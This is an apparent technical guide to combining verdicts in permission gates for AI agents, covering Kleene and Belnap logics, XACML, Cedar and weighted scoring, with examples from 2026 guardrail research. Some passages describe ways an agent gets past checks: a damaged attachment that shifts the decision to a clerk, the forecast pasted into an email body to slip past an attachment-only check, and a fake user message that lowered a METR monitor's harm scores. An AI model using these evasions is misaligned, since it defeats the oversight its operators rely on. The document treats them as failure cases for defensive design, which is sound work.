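Kleene's strong tables can also escalate an action that needs no review. Suppose the company has an audit agreement that permits final figures to go to the auditor and a confidentiality agreement that permits drafts. Either agreement is enough, so the check combines the two rules with strong "or", which takes the less strict verdict. If the forecast's status is missing, both rules return unknown, and so does the check. But the email is permissible either way:

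| Status of the forecast | Rule for drafts | Rule for final figures | Either rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | True | False | Allow |
| Final | False | True | Allow |
| Missing, under Kleene's tables | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Supervaluation, a method from philosophical logic, avoids this needless review. It fills in the missing facts in every possible way and works out the result each time. If the result is always allow or always deny, that is the verdict. Otherwise, the verdict is unknown. Supervaluation allows the email here without anyone having to find out the status.

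The same weakness can cause a false allow when rules conflict. Suppose one check lets only final figures leave the company by email and another lets only drafts leave, perhaps because someone forgot to remove an old rule. One of them always denies the email when the status of the figures is known. If the status is missing, both return unknown and the gate escalates to a clerk, who may approve an email that the rules would forbid whatever its status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy evaluates a formula of this form, "(p and not p) or q", with p at ½ and q false. The result is ½, although the formula would be false if p were either true or false.

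A gate that receives only verdicts can't use supervaluation. Two unknowns from the rules about drafts and final figures should give allow, but two unknowns from unrelated rules should give unknown. A table can't return different answers for the same pair of inputs, so the gate would have to examine the conditions behind the rules. If n yes-or-no facts are missing, there can be up to 2ⁿ completions, or 1,024 for ten facts and over a billion for thirty.

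Supervaluation also assumes that the list of possibilities is complete. If the finance department has withdrawn the forecast, it is neither a draft nor final, and neither agreement covers it. Kleene's tables escalate that email, while supervaluation over "draft" and "final" sends it.

Paoli and St. John note that strong Kleene logic has no theorems, meaning no formula is true under every assignment of values. This is useful in a gate, though logicians may regard it as a defect, because a rule built from facts with "and", "or" and "not" cannot return allow when all of its facts are missing. Supervaluation does not guarantee this. For most gates it is better to keep Kleene's tables and rewrite the rules. If the auditor may receive both drafts and final figures, one rule can permit both without looking up the status, and somebody should remove one of the conflicting checks.

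### The complete reducer

The reducer is the part of the gate that turns several verdicts into one. It needs the strictest-verdict rule, the clause for an empty set and the list of required checks:

```
combine(action, required_checks):
    if required_checks is empty:
        return unknown

    start every required check on the action
    unsettled = false

    for each check, when it finishes or reaches its deadline:
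        if it returned deny:
            return deny
        if it did not return allow:
            unsettled = true

    if unsettled:
        return unknown
    return allow
```

The second test in the loop catches crashes, timeouts, checks that failed to load and misspelt answers as well as "unknown", because none of them is an allow. The reducer returns allow only on its last line, so it can't return allow if it crashes. If it returns nothing, the application should escalate the action, as it would after an unknown.

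The table runs the reducer on the auditor's email.

| Situation | Recipient list | Classification | Sending limit | Combined verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public file, 3 emails sent | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Confidential file, 3 emails sent | Allow | Deny | Allow | Deny |
| Classification times out, 3 emails sent | Allow | No answer | Allow | Unknown |
| Classification times out, 20 emails sent | Allow | No answer | Deny | Deny |
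| Classification check fails to load, 3 emails sent | Allow | Absent | Allow | Unknown |
| List of required checks is empty | None | None | None | Unknown |

When 3 emails have been sent and the classification service is down, two checks quickly return allow, and the reducer waits for the third until the deadline. It then sets "unsettled" to true and returns unknown. When 20 emails have been sent, the sending limit returns deny almost at once, and the reducer stops there.

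Stopping early can leave the log incomplete. If an email is over the limit and also contains a confidential file, the log may include only the reason that arrived first. The company might then raise the limit and find that the gate still refuses the email because of the file. To record every reason, the gate can refuse immediately and let the other checks finish in the background.

### Recent agent designs

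Several agent designs from 2026 use a restrictiveness order, with different names and numbers of verdicts:

- **AgentBound:** permit, review, deny.
- **VeriWeave:** allow, review, deny.
- **MAS-Guard:** allow, reflection, confirmation, block.
- **Besanson's gates:** admit, substitute, degrade, escalate, block.

*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) presents AgentBound, which combines verdicts from three authorities. The first covers the access that the owner has delegated to the agent, the second covers the owner's rules of behaviour, and the third covers the action's effects on the target site. The strictest verdict becomes the final decision, while conditions and required approvals accumulate. In an example receipt for launching an advertising campaign, the delegation permits the launch but the owner's rules call for review, so the final decision is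 review. The receipt lists no verdict from the site, so an auditor couldn't tell whether the site's contract permitted the launch or the gate never checked it. This is another reason to record every required check. Kaul and colleagues have not yet published test results.

Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026) built *MAS-Guard* for systems of one or more agents. It adds a verdict called "reflection" between allowing an action and asking the user. Reflection lets the action proceed and gives the agent feedback so that it can correct itself. The researchers report that MAS-Guard reduced successful attacks by 71.5 to 86.3 per cent compared with unguarded agents, across six benchmarks and three agent models. Those figures are for the whole system, so they don't show how much the order of the verdicts contributed.

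The proofs about joins also apply to these longer orders, but a strict-sounding verdict may not stop the action. Besanson therefore separates the five responses into those that let some version of the action run (admit, substitute and degrade) and those that hold it (escalate and block). *Law at the Speed of AI* has a "forward" verdict that passes the decision to another control system. This verdict has no obvious place in a restrictiveness order, because the other system could return anything from allow to deny.

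The middle verdict in these designs can mean either that information is missing or that review is mandatory even when every fact is available. *Law at the Speed of AI* escalates when its clauses can't resolve an event, but also when a clause requires escalation. In MAS-Guard, each safeguard reports whether it found a violation, and the configuration decides which violations need confirmation. Taking the strictest verdict works equally well for mandatory reviews and missing facts, but the information order describes only missing facts. A retry may supply a missing label, but if the rules require a manager's approval, retrying will return the same verdict until the manager answers.

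## One unknown or several: error, silence, conflict and missing rules

An unknown verdict is enough to hold an email, but what should happen next depends on the cause. If the classification service timed out, the gate can retry in a minute, but if nobody ever labeled the file, retrying will give the same result.

### Six reasons for an unknown

At least six situations can leave a gate without a clear allow or deny:

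| Reason | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| No rule matches | The agent wants to put the forecast in a shared web folder, but the rules only cover email | Refuse, and report the gap to whoever writes the rules |
| An attribute is missing | The file has no label | Ask someone who knows the file to label it |
| The evaluator fails | The classification service times out | Try again, then escalate |
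| A classifier is unsure | A model puts the chance that the text is confidential at 50 per cent | Have a person read the file |
| Rules conflict | Finance permits email to the auditor and legal forbids it | Refuse, and have the two departments fix the rules |
| A rule demands review | Every forecast needs the finance director's approval | Ask the finance director |

Default deny already decides the first case and "deny dominates" decides the fifth, so neither has to wait for a person. Someone should still hear about both, because the same refusal will recur every quarter until the rules change.

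The gate can keep its three verdicts and attach a reason to each unknown, instead of adding a verdict for each reason. Suppose the file has no label and the forecast also needs the finance director's approval. If a clerk adds the label, the email stays on hold because the approval is still missing. It makes sense to get the label first, since a confidential file can't go out even if the director approves.

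A missing attribute doesn't always make a condition unknown. *Formal Specification and Integration of Distributed Security Policies* (Mejri and Yahyaoui, 2016) treats a condition as a list of accepted values. If the attribute has a value, the condition is true when that value is on the list and false when it isn't. If the attribute is missing, the condition is true when the list contains every possible value, false when the list is empty, and unknown otherwise. A rule that lets staff send files with any label to the auditor can therefore be decided even when the label is missing.

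An unsure classifier is different because it does return an answer, though not a fully reliable one. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for agents in military staff work. The monitor ranks four verdicts from mildest to most severe (satisfied, presumably satisfied, presumably violated and violated) and takes the most severe one its components return. A component that relies on guesswork can return only the two "presumably" verdicts, so it can't produce a definite refusal by itself. The operator chooses whether to refuse presumed violations or escalate them.

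In the paper's simulations, refusing presumed violations stopped every attack and blocked none of the harmless runs. However, "presumably violated" meant only that a word from a fixed list had appeared, and the verdict came with no error rate. A verdict of "presumably satisfied" lets the action run under both settings, so a company that wants a person to see every doubtful email would have to escalate that verdict too.

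### When there is nothing to check

A check can also return unknown when it shouldn't. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) studies programs that judge whether an agent has finished its work properly. Each program returns pass, reject or "incapacity", which means it could not judge the work. The paper allows incapacity only when somebody ran the checking program incorrectly or when one of the checker's own files is missing or unreadable. If the agent's work is empty or malformed, the checker must return pass or reject, because the paper counts "there was nothing to check" as an answer about the work.

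When a checker can't read a file, the right response depends on whose file it is. If the agent wrote the file, the checker should report the problem so that the agent can try again. If the file holds the checker's own reference data, another attempt is pointless because the agent isn't allowed to change it. The error message may be identical in both cases, so Bhardwaj and colleagues distinguish them by who owns the file. Before the run, the task's author lists the files that the agent may not touch, and only a fault in one of those can count as incapacity.

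They adopted the rule after making this mistake themselves. Twenty-four of their checkers had returned incapacity for empty or malformed work, so an agent that produced a broken file was stopped instead of being told to fix it. The mistake also distorted their tests of the checkers, in which they deliberately damaged finished work and counted how often a checker still accepted it. Of 233 damaged samples, 84 were recorded as "not judged" and left out of the calculation, which partly explains why the error rate looked good.

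Their checkers judge finished work rather than permissions, but the ownership test also works well here. If the agent leaves the recipient field blank or attaches a file that nothing can open, the gate should refuse the request and give the reason. If it returned unknown instead, an agent under hostile influence could attach a damaged file so that a tired clerk, rather than the automatic checks, would decide on the email. If the company's classification service is down, the gate should return unknown.

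An email with no attachment gives the classification check nothing to classify. The check should return allow, because returning unknown would send every plain message to review. But then the agent can paste the forecast into the body, and a check that inspects only attachments will allow that too. Bhardwaj and colleagues call a check vacuous if the absence of the thing it checks is enough to satisfy it, and they found 47 such checks in code that had already passed review. One was supposed to catch invented legal citations, but it searched only for the names of law reports in its reference list, so it never examined an invented case from a report that wasn't listed. The email check needs to cover everything that leaves the company, including the body and any links.

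Cases that really couldn't be judged still need to be recorded, for example with the "unevaluated" state described earlier, but counting them separately doesn't make the remaining figures representative. Bhardwaj and colleagues had this problem in an experiment for *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*. They planned 2,000 runs with a particular model as the first of two agents, but the model gave 1,365 unusable responses, nearly all of them empty. The first agent failed in one of the remaining 635 runs, or about 0.16 per cent. If every unusable response had counted as a failure, the rate would have been 68 per cent. The researchers warn that a model that returns no text might well have failed the task too. A company should therefore publish the number of unevaluated emails next to its compliance rate.

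### XACML's six outcomes

Access-control languages handled failed checks long before AI agents existed. XACML (eXtensible Access Control Markup Language) is an OASIS consortium standard for writing rules about who may do what. Each rule has an effect, either permit or deny, and a target and a condition that determine which requests it applies to. Policies group rules, and policy sets group policies.

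Crampton and Williams (2017), in *Canonical Completeness in Lattice-Based Languages for Attribute-Based Access Control*, describe how the treatment of errors changed. Version 2.0 had a single "indeterminate" outcome for evaluations that went wrong. Version 3.0 also records which decisions the evaluation might have reached, which makes six outcomes:

| Outcome | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Permit | A rule permits the request |
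| Deny | A rule forbids it |
| Not applicable | No rule applies |
| Indeterminate permit | Without the error, the result could have been permit but not deny |
| Indeterminate deny | Without the error, the result could have been deny but not permit |
| Indeterminate deny-permit | Without the error, the result could have been either |

The split is possible because a rule has only one effect. A rule that forbids sending confidential files can deny an email or not apply to it, but it can never permit one. If a file's confidentiality label is missing, the rule's result is therefore indeterminate deny. *The Logic of XACML* (Ramli, Nielson and Nielson, 2011) extends this to errors in the target of a whole policy. Its formal version of the standard combines the policy's rules and then weakens the result, for example from permit to indeterminate permit, because the policy might not have applied.

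### Deny-overrides on two emails

XACML has several algorithms for combining results. Deny-overrides is the closest to "deny dominates". Ramli and colleagues list its seven steps from the standard, and the algorithm stops at the first step whose condition holds.

An agent tries to send two emails to the auditor. For both, a rule about recipients returns permit. The rule that forbids further emails does not apply, because the agent is under its sending limit.

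- **First email:** The file's label is missing, so the rule against confidential files returns indeterminate deny.
- **Second email:** The label is public, so that rule does not apply. Another rule permits email from members of the audit project, but the project directory is down, so it returns indeterminate permit.

| Step | Condition | Outcome | First email | Second email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
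| 1 | Any deny | Deny | No | No |
| 2 | Any indeterminate deny-permit | Indeterminate deny-permit | No | No |
| 3 | An indeterminate deny together with a permit or an indeterminate permit | Indeterminate deny-permit | **Yes** | No |
| 4 | Any indeterminate deny | Indeterminate deny | | No |
| 5 | Any permit | Permit | | **Yes** |
| 6 | Any indeterminate permit | Indeterminate permit | | |
| 7 | None of the above | Not applicable | | |

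Filling in the missing facts explains the results. The first email is forbidden if the file is confidential and permitted if it isn't, so the gate can't decide without the label. The recipient rule already permits the second email. The broken rule could only have added another permit or not applied, so it couldn't have changed the result.

This is why an indeterminate result has to include its possible effect. If there were only one kind of indeterminate result, the algorithm would receive a permit and an error for both emails. It would have to treat them alike, and either send a possibly confidential file or hold a harmless email.

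The reducer in the previous section would hold the second email too if the audit-project rule were one of its required checks. It treats every check as a requirement, whereas in XACML one permit is enough if nothing forbids the request. To require a public label in XACML, a company therefore has to write a prohibition, such as "deny unless the label is public".

It's easy to lose the distinction when summarising the algorithm. Mejri and Yahyaoui describe deny-overrides in words as accepting a request if no policy denies it and at least one accepts it, which would send the first email. Their formal version gets it right. It gives each policy a pair of values, a for accept and d for deny, and combines two policies as follows:

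accept = (a₁ and not d₂) or (a₂ and not d₁)

deny = d₁ or d₂

For the first email, the recipient rule has a₁ true and d₁ false, while the rule against confidential files has a₂ false and d₂ unknown. Under Kleene's tables, accept and deny are then both unknown, so the result is indeterminate deny-permit.

Ramli and colleagues also show that deny-overrides is a join, but in a partial order with six values. Deny is at the top, and indeterminate deny-permit is just below it. The order then splits into two branches, one with indeterminate deny and the other with permit above indeterminate permit. Both branches meet at not applicable, at the bottom. This order has a practical advantage over the one with three verdicts because the join of an empty set is not applicable instead of allow, so a missing configuration file can't produce a permit.

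The program that enforces the decision can still undo this. Ramli (2015), in *Detecting Incompleteness, Conflicting and Unreachability XACML Policies using Answer Set Programming*, describes deny-biased enforcement points, which let a request through only after a permit, and permit-biased ones, which block a request only after a deny. A permit-biased enforcement point would send the first email despite the missing label. It would also let through any request that no policy covers, so an intruder can look for one.

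Neither kind escalates anything. A permission gate for an agent could instead run the action after a permit and refuse it after a deny or not-applicable result. It should usually escalate an indeterminate permit or an indeterminate deny-permit, since the missing fact might make the action permissible. An indeterminate deny doesn't need review if the gate refuses anything without a permit, because the missing fact could only turn it into a deny or not-applicable result.

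### Belnap's four values

Rules can also disagree when every fact is available. Most XACML algorithms hide this because they return a single decision. If finance permits an email and legal forbids it, deny-overrides returns deny, just as it would if both had forbidden it. Ramli suggests looking for such conflicts separately, since a conflict may mean that one department made a mistake. XACML's "only-one-applicable" algorithm does detect when two policies apply to the same request, but it then returns an indeterminate outcome, which looks like an error, even if both policies permit the request.

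Belnap's logic, which handles incomplete and contradictory information, has a value for each situation. Besides true and false, it has "neither", for too little information, and "both", for too much. Crampton and Williams describe two orders on these values:

- **The truth order** has false at the bottom and true at the top. "Neither" and "both" are in between and unranked against each other.
- **The knowledge order** is the information order from the previous section, with "neither" in place of unknown and "both" added at the top.

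Bruns and Huth used this logic for PBel, a language for access policies. True means that a policy permits the request, false that it denies it, "neither" that no policy applies, and "both" that policies conflict. If finance permits the auditor's email and legal forbids it, the join in the knowledge order is "both". If legal instead has no rule, the join is a permit.

PBel also has an operator that replaces one value with another. A company can replace "neither" with deny, which gives it default deny, and separately decide what to do with "both". It can also use the operator to rank policies, for example by falling back to its general policy when finance's policy returns "neither".

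If one department's policy returns "neither" and another's returns "both", combining them with "and" in the truth order gives deny, because deny is the only value below the other two. This is safe, but it hides the conflict again. To keep the conflict visible, a gate should first combine the departments' results in the knowledge order and then resolve "both".

### Treating an error as a conflict

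Belnap's logic has no separate value for an evaluation that failed. Ramli and colleagues report that Bruns and Huth suggested using "both" for XACML's indeterminate result, and object that this gives the wrong answer. Their example combines a permit with an indeterminate result under permit-overrides, the XACML algorithm in which a permit wins. They write the PBel version as

(p ⊕ q)[both → deny],

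where ⊕ is the join in the knowledge order and the brackets replace "both" with deny. The join of a permit and "both" is "both", which then becomes deny. XACML returns permit.

The example is flawed as printed. The formula also returns deny when it combines an ordinary permit with an ordinary deny, so it can't be permit-overrides. It works as deny-overrides for policies that evaluate without errors.

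The objection still holds after that correction. The second email combines a permit with an indeterminate permit. XACML's deny-overrides permits it, while the formula turns the error into a conflict and the conflict into a deny. Permit-overrides has a worse problem, because a failed check would override a prohibition that worked. If "both" becomes permit, as that algorithm requires, then a deny combined with a broken prohibition gives a permit, whereas XACML gives a deny.

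The underlying mistake is to treat a possible result as an actual one. "Both" means there are grounds to permit and grounds to deny. A broken prohibition provides no grounds to permit, and may not provide any to deny. Ramli and colleagues accept the comparison only for indeterminate deny-permit. Even there, an error and a conflict need different responses, because retrying may clear an error but won't settle a disagreement between finance and legal.

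They also examine an alternative by Ni and colleagues, which represents an unknown as the set of decisions that are still possible. Indeterminate permit, for example, is the set {permit, not applicable}. The alternative's deny-overrides formula combines two indeterminate permits into a definite permit, so if two permissions both fail to evaluate, the gate would send an email that perhaps neither of them covers. Working through each pair of possibilities avoids this. The result is permit if either decision is permit, and not applicable otherwise, so the set should stay {permit, not applicable}, as in XACML.

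Belnap's logic is still useful for its original purpose, telling silence from disagreement. A gate can use it for the results of checks that ran properly and record errors separately.

### Which combinations a language can express

Crampton and Williams compare policy languages by the combining rules they can express. With four decisions, two policies can produce 16 pairs of results. A combining rule assigns a decision to each pair, so there are 4¹⁶ possible rules, or over four billion. A language is functionally complete if its operators can express every such rule, for any number of policies. PBel is functionally complete with three operators, and so is PTaCL, the language from the previous section that mixes Kleene's tables. XACML has twelve combining algorithms but is not functionally complete, so a company may be unable to write the exact policy it wants and have to use an approximation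 or add its own algorithm.

Being able to express a table doesn't make it easy to write. In PTaCL, permit-overrides for two decisions d and d′ is

(d ∨ ∼d′) ∧ (∼d ∨ d′),

which few administrators would come up with or recognise. A canonically complete language has a standard form that anyone can copy from the table. For each row with a result above the lowest value, the administrator writes an expression that returns that result for that row's inputs and the lowest value for all others. Joining these expressions gives the whole table. Crampton and Williams prove that PBel lacks this property, and they design a version of PTaCL with four values that has it.

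A language that can express every table for combining verdicts can express one in which two denies produce a permit. For a permission gate, it seems safer to use an expressive language inside a single check, where the company's rules may be complicated, and to keep the fixed strictest-verdict rule for combining the checks.

### When the language skips a broken policy

The other way to fit errors into Belnap's logic is to treat them as "neither". Ramli and colleagues think this is too weak, because a prohibition that produces an error then counts as one that didn't apply. Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services, deliberately handles errors in much the same way.

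Cedar has permit and forbid policies. It denies by default, and a forbid policy that applies overrides any permit. If a policy raises an error, Cedar skips it and decides on the rest. The argument for skipping it is availability, because if any error caused a denial, one badly written policy could block every request in the company.

Skipping a permit policy that raises an error is safe because it only removes a reason to allow the request, but skipping a forbid policy that raises an error can let a harmful action through. Suppose one policy permits email to the auditor and another forbids it when the file's label is "confidential". If the file has no label, reading the label raises an error, so Cedar skips the forbid policy and allows the email.

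The table compares the three treatments. The middle column reads an error as "both" and then turns "both" into deny.

| Results | XACML deny-overrides | Error read as a conflict | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit, broken permission | Permit | Deny | Allow |
| Permit, broken prohibition | Indeterminate deny-permit | Deny | **Allow** |
| Broken permission only | Indeterminate permit | Deny | Deny |
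| Broken prohibition only | Indeterminate deny | Deny | Deny |
| Deny, broken permission | Deny | Deny | Deny |

Kekatos and colleagues use a similar convention in their monitor, where a condition about an undefined object counts as false, so a record that doesn't exist yet is never "outside its release domain". This is reasonable when the record doesn't exist, but it could hide a violation when the record exists and its location is missing. Counting an undefined condition as false is safe for a requirement, such as "the director has approved", but unsafe for a prohibition, such as "the file is confidential".

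Administrators can avoid the problem in Cedar by writing the prohibition so that a missing label triggers it:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"sendEmail", resource)
unless { resource has label && resource.label == "public" };
```

If the file has no label, the test `resource has label` is false, so Cedar does not try to read the label. The "unless" condition is then false, the prohibition applies, and Cedar denies the email. Cedar's validator can also catch many such mistakes before anyone uses the policy, by comparing it with a description of the data. If that description marks the label as optional, the validator rejects a policy that reads the label without first checking that it exists. If the description marks the label as required but the application supplies a file without one, the policy can still fail at run time.

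Cedar returns a list of errors along with its decision, and a permission gate should read that list before acting on an allow. The gate can look up each failed policy. If any was a prohibition, the gate should change the allow to unknown and hold the email, but the allow stands if all of them were permissions.

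## Strictest verdict, vote or score: what each lets through

Under the strictest-verdict rule, one check can stop an email that every other check allows. A gate could instead take a majority vote, or give each verdict a score and send the email if the total is high enough. Either of these rules could let the confidential forecast go to the auditor, because the checks that allow the email can outweigh the one that would stop it.

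The table applies all three rules to the email checks. For the score, an allow counts as 1, an unknown as ½ and a deny as 0, and the gate sends the email if the average is at least 0.6.

| Situation | Strictest verdict | Majority vote | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three checks allow | Sent | Sent | Sent (1.00) |
| File is confidential | Refused | **Sent** | **Sent** (0.67) |
| Classification times out | Escalated | **Sent** | **Sent** (0.83) |
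| File is confidential and the daily limit is used up | Refused | Refused | Refused (0.33) |

In the second row, two allows outweigh the deny.

### Voting on a single question

A vote makes more sense when all the checks test for the same thing, as when several sensors measure the same pressure. The company could have three language models read the file and judge whether it is confidential. Suppose each model misjudges 10 per cent of files, independently of the others.

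| Rule | Confidential files sent | Public files held |
|---|---|---|
| One model decides | 10% | 10% |
| Any model can hold the file | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Two of three must agree to hold it | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three must agree to hold it | 27.1% | 0.1% |

The majority is wrong only if at least two of the three models are wrong, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, so the vote makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than a single model. If a leak costs $1,000 and a perfect review costs $2, as in the earlier example, the vote is cheaper than letting any one model hold a file only when fewer than about 1.8 per cent of files are confidential.

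These figures are too optimistic if the models make the same mistakes. Handschuh and colleagues warn about this in a related case, where a model judges answers written by another model of the same family with the same prompt. They also suggest treating a disagreement between models as unclear instead of letting the majority decide. In this example, that would escalate about 27 per cent of files.

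The vote produces one verdict on confidentiality. The gate can then combine it with the verdicts on the address and the daily limit by taking the strictest.

### When a weighted sum can overrule a deny

A weighted sum lets some checks count for more than others. Let sᵢ be the score from check i, between 0 for a deny and 1 for an allow, and let wᵢ be its weight. The gate allows the action if

w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ ≥ τ,

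where τ is the threshold. Besanson works out when such a sum can allow an action that one of the checks has denied.

Let W be the sum of all the weights. If check j denies the action, its score is 0 and the total can't exceed W − wⱼ, which it reaches when every other check returns a full allow. This maximum is largest for the check with the smallest weight. A weighted sum can therefore allow a denied action exactly when

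τ ≤ W − (smallest weight).

Suppose the three email checks each have a weight of 1, so W is 3 and the right-hand side is 2.

- **Threshold of 2.5:** A confidential file scores at most 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, so the gate refuses it. The same goes for any other email with a deny.
- **Threshold of 2:** The confidential file still scores 2, which is now enough, and the gate sends it.

Besanson claimed in an early draft that every such score must let some denied action through if it allows anything. An independent reviewer refuted this with the first of these two settings. Adding up scores is safe if the threshold is high enough, but the weights then don't affect the choice between allow and deny, because a single deny always blocks the action.

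With unequal weights, some checks may still be able to block an action on their own while others no longer can. If classification has a weight of 0.5, the recipient list 0.3 and the sending limit 0.2, a threshold of 0.75 stops confidential files and forbidden addresses. But an email that fails only the sending limit scores 0.8 and passes.

A safe threshold can also become unsafe when the company adds a check. With n equally weighted checks, an email that one check denies and the rest allow has an average score of (n − 1)/n. If the pass mark is 0.9, the email fails with nine checks, because 8/9 is about 0.89. With ten checks, it scores exactly 0.9 and goes out. Under the strictest-verdict rule, adding a check cannot let a denied email through.

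An action gets through more easily with an unknown verdict than with a deny, because unknowns usually score above zero. Besanson scores "escalate" at 0.25 and "block" at 0. With three checks weighted 1 each and a threshold of 2.2, the gate stops an email that one check blocks and the other two allow (2.0), but sends it if the first check escalates it to a person instead (2.25). Besanson noticed the difference when 25 of 800 random tests disagreed with the formula. In all 25, an escalation, not a block, had held the action.

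Besanson also tested every combination of responses from a gate with three checks. Each check can give any of the five responses described earlier, which makes 125 combinations, and the strictest-response rule holds 98 of them. Besanson then tried 66 sets of weights with four thresholds each, or 264 settings. The worst setting allowed 48 of the 98 combinations that the strictest-response rule holds.

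That maximum comes from an extreme setting, with all the weight on one check and a threshold of 0.5. The gate then ignores the other two checks, which few companies would choose deliberately. But the number of combinations is a poor guide to how often a gate will fail in use. In Besanson's simulated purchasing system, the worst settings released an average of 13,775 held decisions, while one run of the simulation held 13,793 in total. Most of those decisions had been stopped by a single check, so a setting that ignored that check released nearly all the held decisions.

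### A credential request that scores 0.38

Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, found a weighted sum of this kind in the documentation of TypeSafe, a vendor of evaluation software. The example adds up three weighted probabilities that a message is harmful, and quarantines the message if the total reaches 0.6. Asking for someone's credentials has a weight of 0.45. If the software assigns this a probability of 85 per cent and finds nothing else wrong, the score is 0.45 × 0.85, or about 0.38, which is too low for the message to be quarantined or sent to a person.

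A better classifier wouldn't help, because even a credential request detected with full confidence scores only 0.45. The other two weights are 0.30 and 0.25, so two full-confidence warnings can total as little as 0.55. The method on another page of the same vendor's documentation avoids this problem by giving each hazard its own threshold.

These scores measure risk, so the veto condition is reversed. One certain warning is guaranteed to stop the message only if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, which is 0.25 here.

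Zabolotnii tested the score, with its published weights and threshold, on 174 made-up file changes by a coding agent. Of these, 87 were harmless, 63 should have been blocked and 24 needed review. The score allowed all the harmless changes, but also 56 of the 63 that should have been blocked and all 24 that needed review. After Zabolotnii fixed some gaps in the checks, a rule that required every check to pass allowed none of the changes that should have been blocked or reviewed, but refused 2 of the harmless ones.

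Zabolotnii then searched for better settings and found that 30 of 114 made the same decisions as the strict rule. All 30 had thresholds low enough for one warning to stop a change. A company can therefore make a score safe, but somebody has to recalculate the threshold whenever the weights change. Taking the strictest verdict avoids that work.

### What scores are good for

Besanson doesn't object to using scores to choose among actions that every check already allows. For example, if the agent may send the forecast by encrypted email, through the auditor's web portal or by courier, a score can weigh speed against cost and convenience. A low score for speed needn't rule out the courier.

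Scores can also combine signs that are weak evidence separately. Suppose 1 in 100,000 emails is an attempt to steal data, and that a new recipient, an unusual hour and a large attachment each appear in 90 per cent of those emails and 9 per cent of legitimate ones. If the signs are independent within each group, each one multiplies the odds of theft by ten. All three together raise the chance from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100, well above the 1 in 500 at which a review became worthwhile in the earlier example. With only two of the signs, the chance is about 1 in 9,000 and the email should go out.

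A gate that held an email for any one of these three signs would hold about 25 per cent of legitimate mail. Requiring all three would hold less than 0.1 per cent of legitimate mail and still catch 73 per cent of the thefts. Multiplying odds is also a weighted sum, since it is equivalent to adding their logarithms.

The score can be one check among several. It returns unknown when the total is high and allow otherwise, and the gate still takes the strictest verdict, so a low score can't release a confidential file. Zabolotnii similarly uses scores to choose where a request goes next, but doesn't let them override a failed check.

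VeriWeave, the gate by Mohsenzadegan and colleagues that can require supporting documents, uses a score in this way. A weighted sum of a document's features, such as its source and whether it is current and signed, determines whether it counts as evidence. In tests on synthetic documents, a good document scored higher than a bad one about 98 per cent of the time. But the scores differed from the actual proportion of good documents by 22.5 percentage points on average, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean an 80 per cent chance that the document is good. VeriWeave therefore only compares the score with a threshold of 0.76, and the permission rules determine the final decision.

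An attacker may also be able to lower the scores a language model gives. Zabolotnii cites a monitor built by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In this monitor, a model scores each tool call out of 10, and the software pauses any call that scores 3 or more. When testers inserted a fake message from the user, the average score of a harmful action fell from 8.1 to 3.7, and 12 of 30 attempts scored below 3.

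### How false holds add up

The strictest-verdict rule has its own cost, because false holds add up, as in the earlier example of ten checks. In general, if n independent checks each wrongly hold a share q of legitimate actions, together they hold

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If any one check can hold an action, ten independent checks that each wrongly hold 2 per cent of acceptable actions will together wrongly hold 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. Twenty such checks will wrongly hold about a third. To keep the combined rate at 2 per cent, each of ten checks could wrongly hold only about 0.2 per cent.

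Real checks often wrongly hold the same emails, such as those with unusual attachments, which lowers the total. The total must be between 2 per cent, the rate for one check, and 20 per cent, the rate if no two checks held the same email.

If the company sends 1,000 legitimate emails a day, a rate of 18 per cent means about 183 needless reviews, at a cost of $366. The tenth check adds about 17 of them, or $33 a day. It pays for itself if it stops at least one $1,000 leak a month that the other nine checks would miss. The company can make the same calculation for each check it considers adding, and leave out those that cost more than they save. It should also consider that reviewers may start approving emails without reading them if nearly all are harmless.

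### The Fail-Safe Union

Handschuh and colleagues call the strictest-verdict rule a Fail-Safe Union when it combines fixed rules with language models. Their example is a payment desk that can release, hold or block a transfer. The rules can check limits and blocked accounts but can't recognise a suspicious message such as "the CEO approved it by phone, do not call back". A model can recognise such a message but may miss a limit. If a transfer of 4,000 carries that message and the limit is 5,000, the rules release it, but the model can still hold it. The record shows which source set the outcome, so a clerk can see why the payment stopped.

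A source that doesn't answer, or whose answer the gate can't read, counts as a hold. Handschuh and colleagues found two hackathon programs that broke this rule. One recorded "yes" when it couldn't reach its model, and the other recorded "clean" when the model's reply was in the wrong format. They also point out a similar gap in their own sample program. If a payment has no amount, the rules return no verdict, so the model decides alone. A list of required checks would close the gap, because the rules' missing verdict would be recorded as unknown.

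The invoice test mentioned earlier came from the same hackathon. The team also tested the code checks without the model. The table shows how many bad invoices each version paid in the main test and in the earlier blind run.

| Version | Main test (300 bad invoices) | Blind test (600 bad invoices) |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 178 | 337 |
| Code checks alone | 89 | 174 |
| Both, with the stricter verdict deciding | 0 | 29 |

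The combination worked well because the model and the code missed different invoices. If their mistakes had been unrelated, about 53 bad invoices would have got past both in the main test and 98 in the blind one. The actual numbers were 0 and 29. Handschuh and colleagues recommend the pattern only for sources that detect different things, and these results support that advice.

If the gate had held an invoice only when both sources objected, it would have paid every bad invoice that either source missed. Based on the overlap, and leaving aside holds caused by failed model calls, that is 267 of 300 in the main test and 482 of 600 in the blind one, far worse than using the code checks alone.

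In the blind test, the combination still paid nearly 5 per cent of the bad invoices. It paid none in the main test, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for that result extends to 1.3 per cent, or about 4 in 300.

### VeriWeave on 60,000 synthetic cases

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues tested VeriWeave on a much larger benchmark. They generated 2,000 cases from each of 30 random seeds, covering public administration, healthcare, finance, software engineering and office work. Some cases included attacks, such as forged signatures, outdated documents or a flood of weak evidence.

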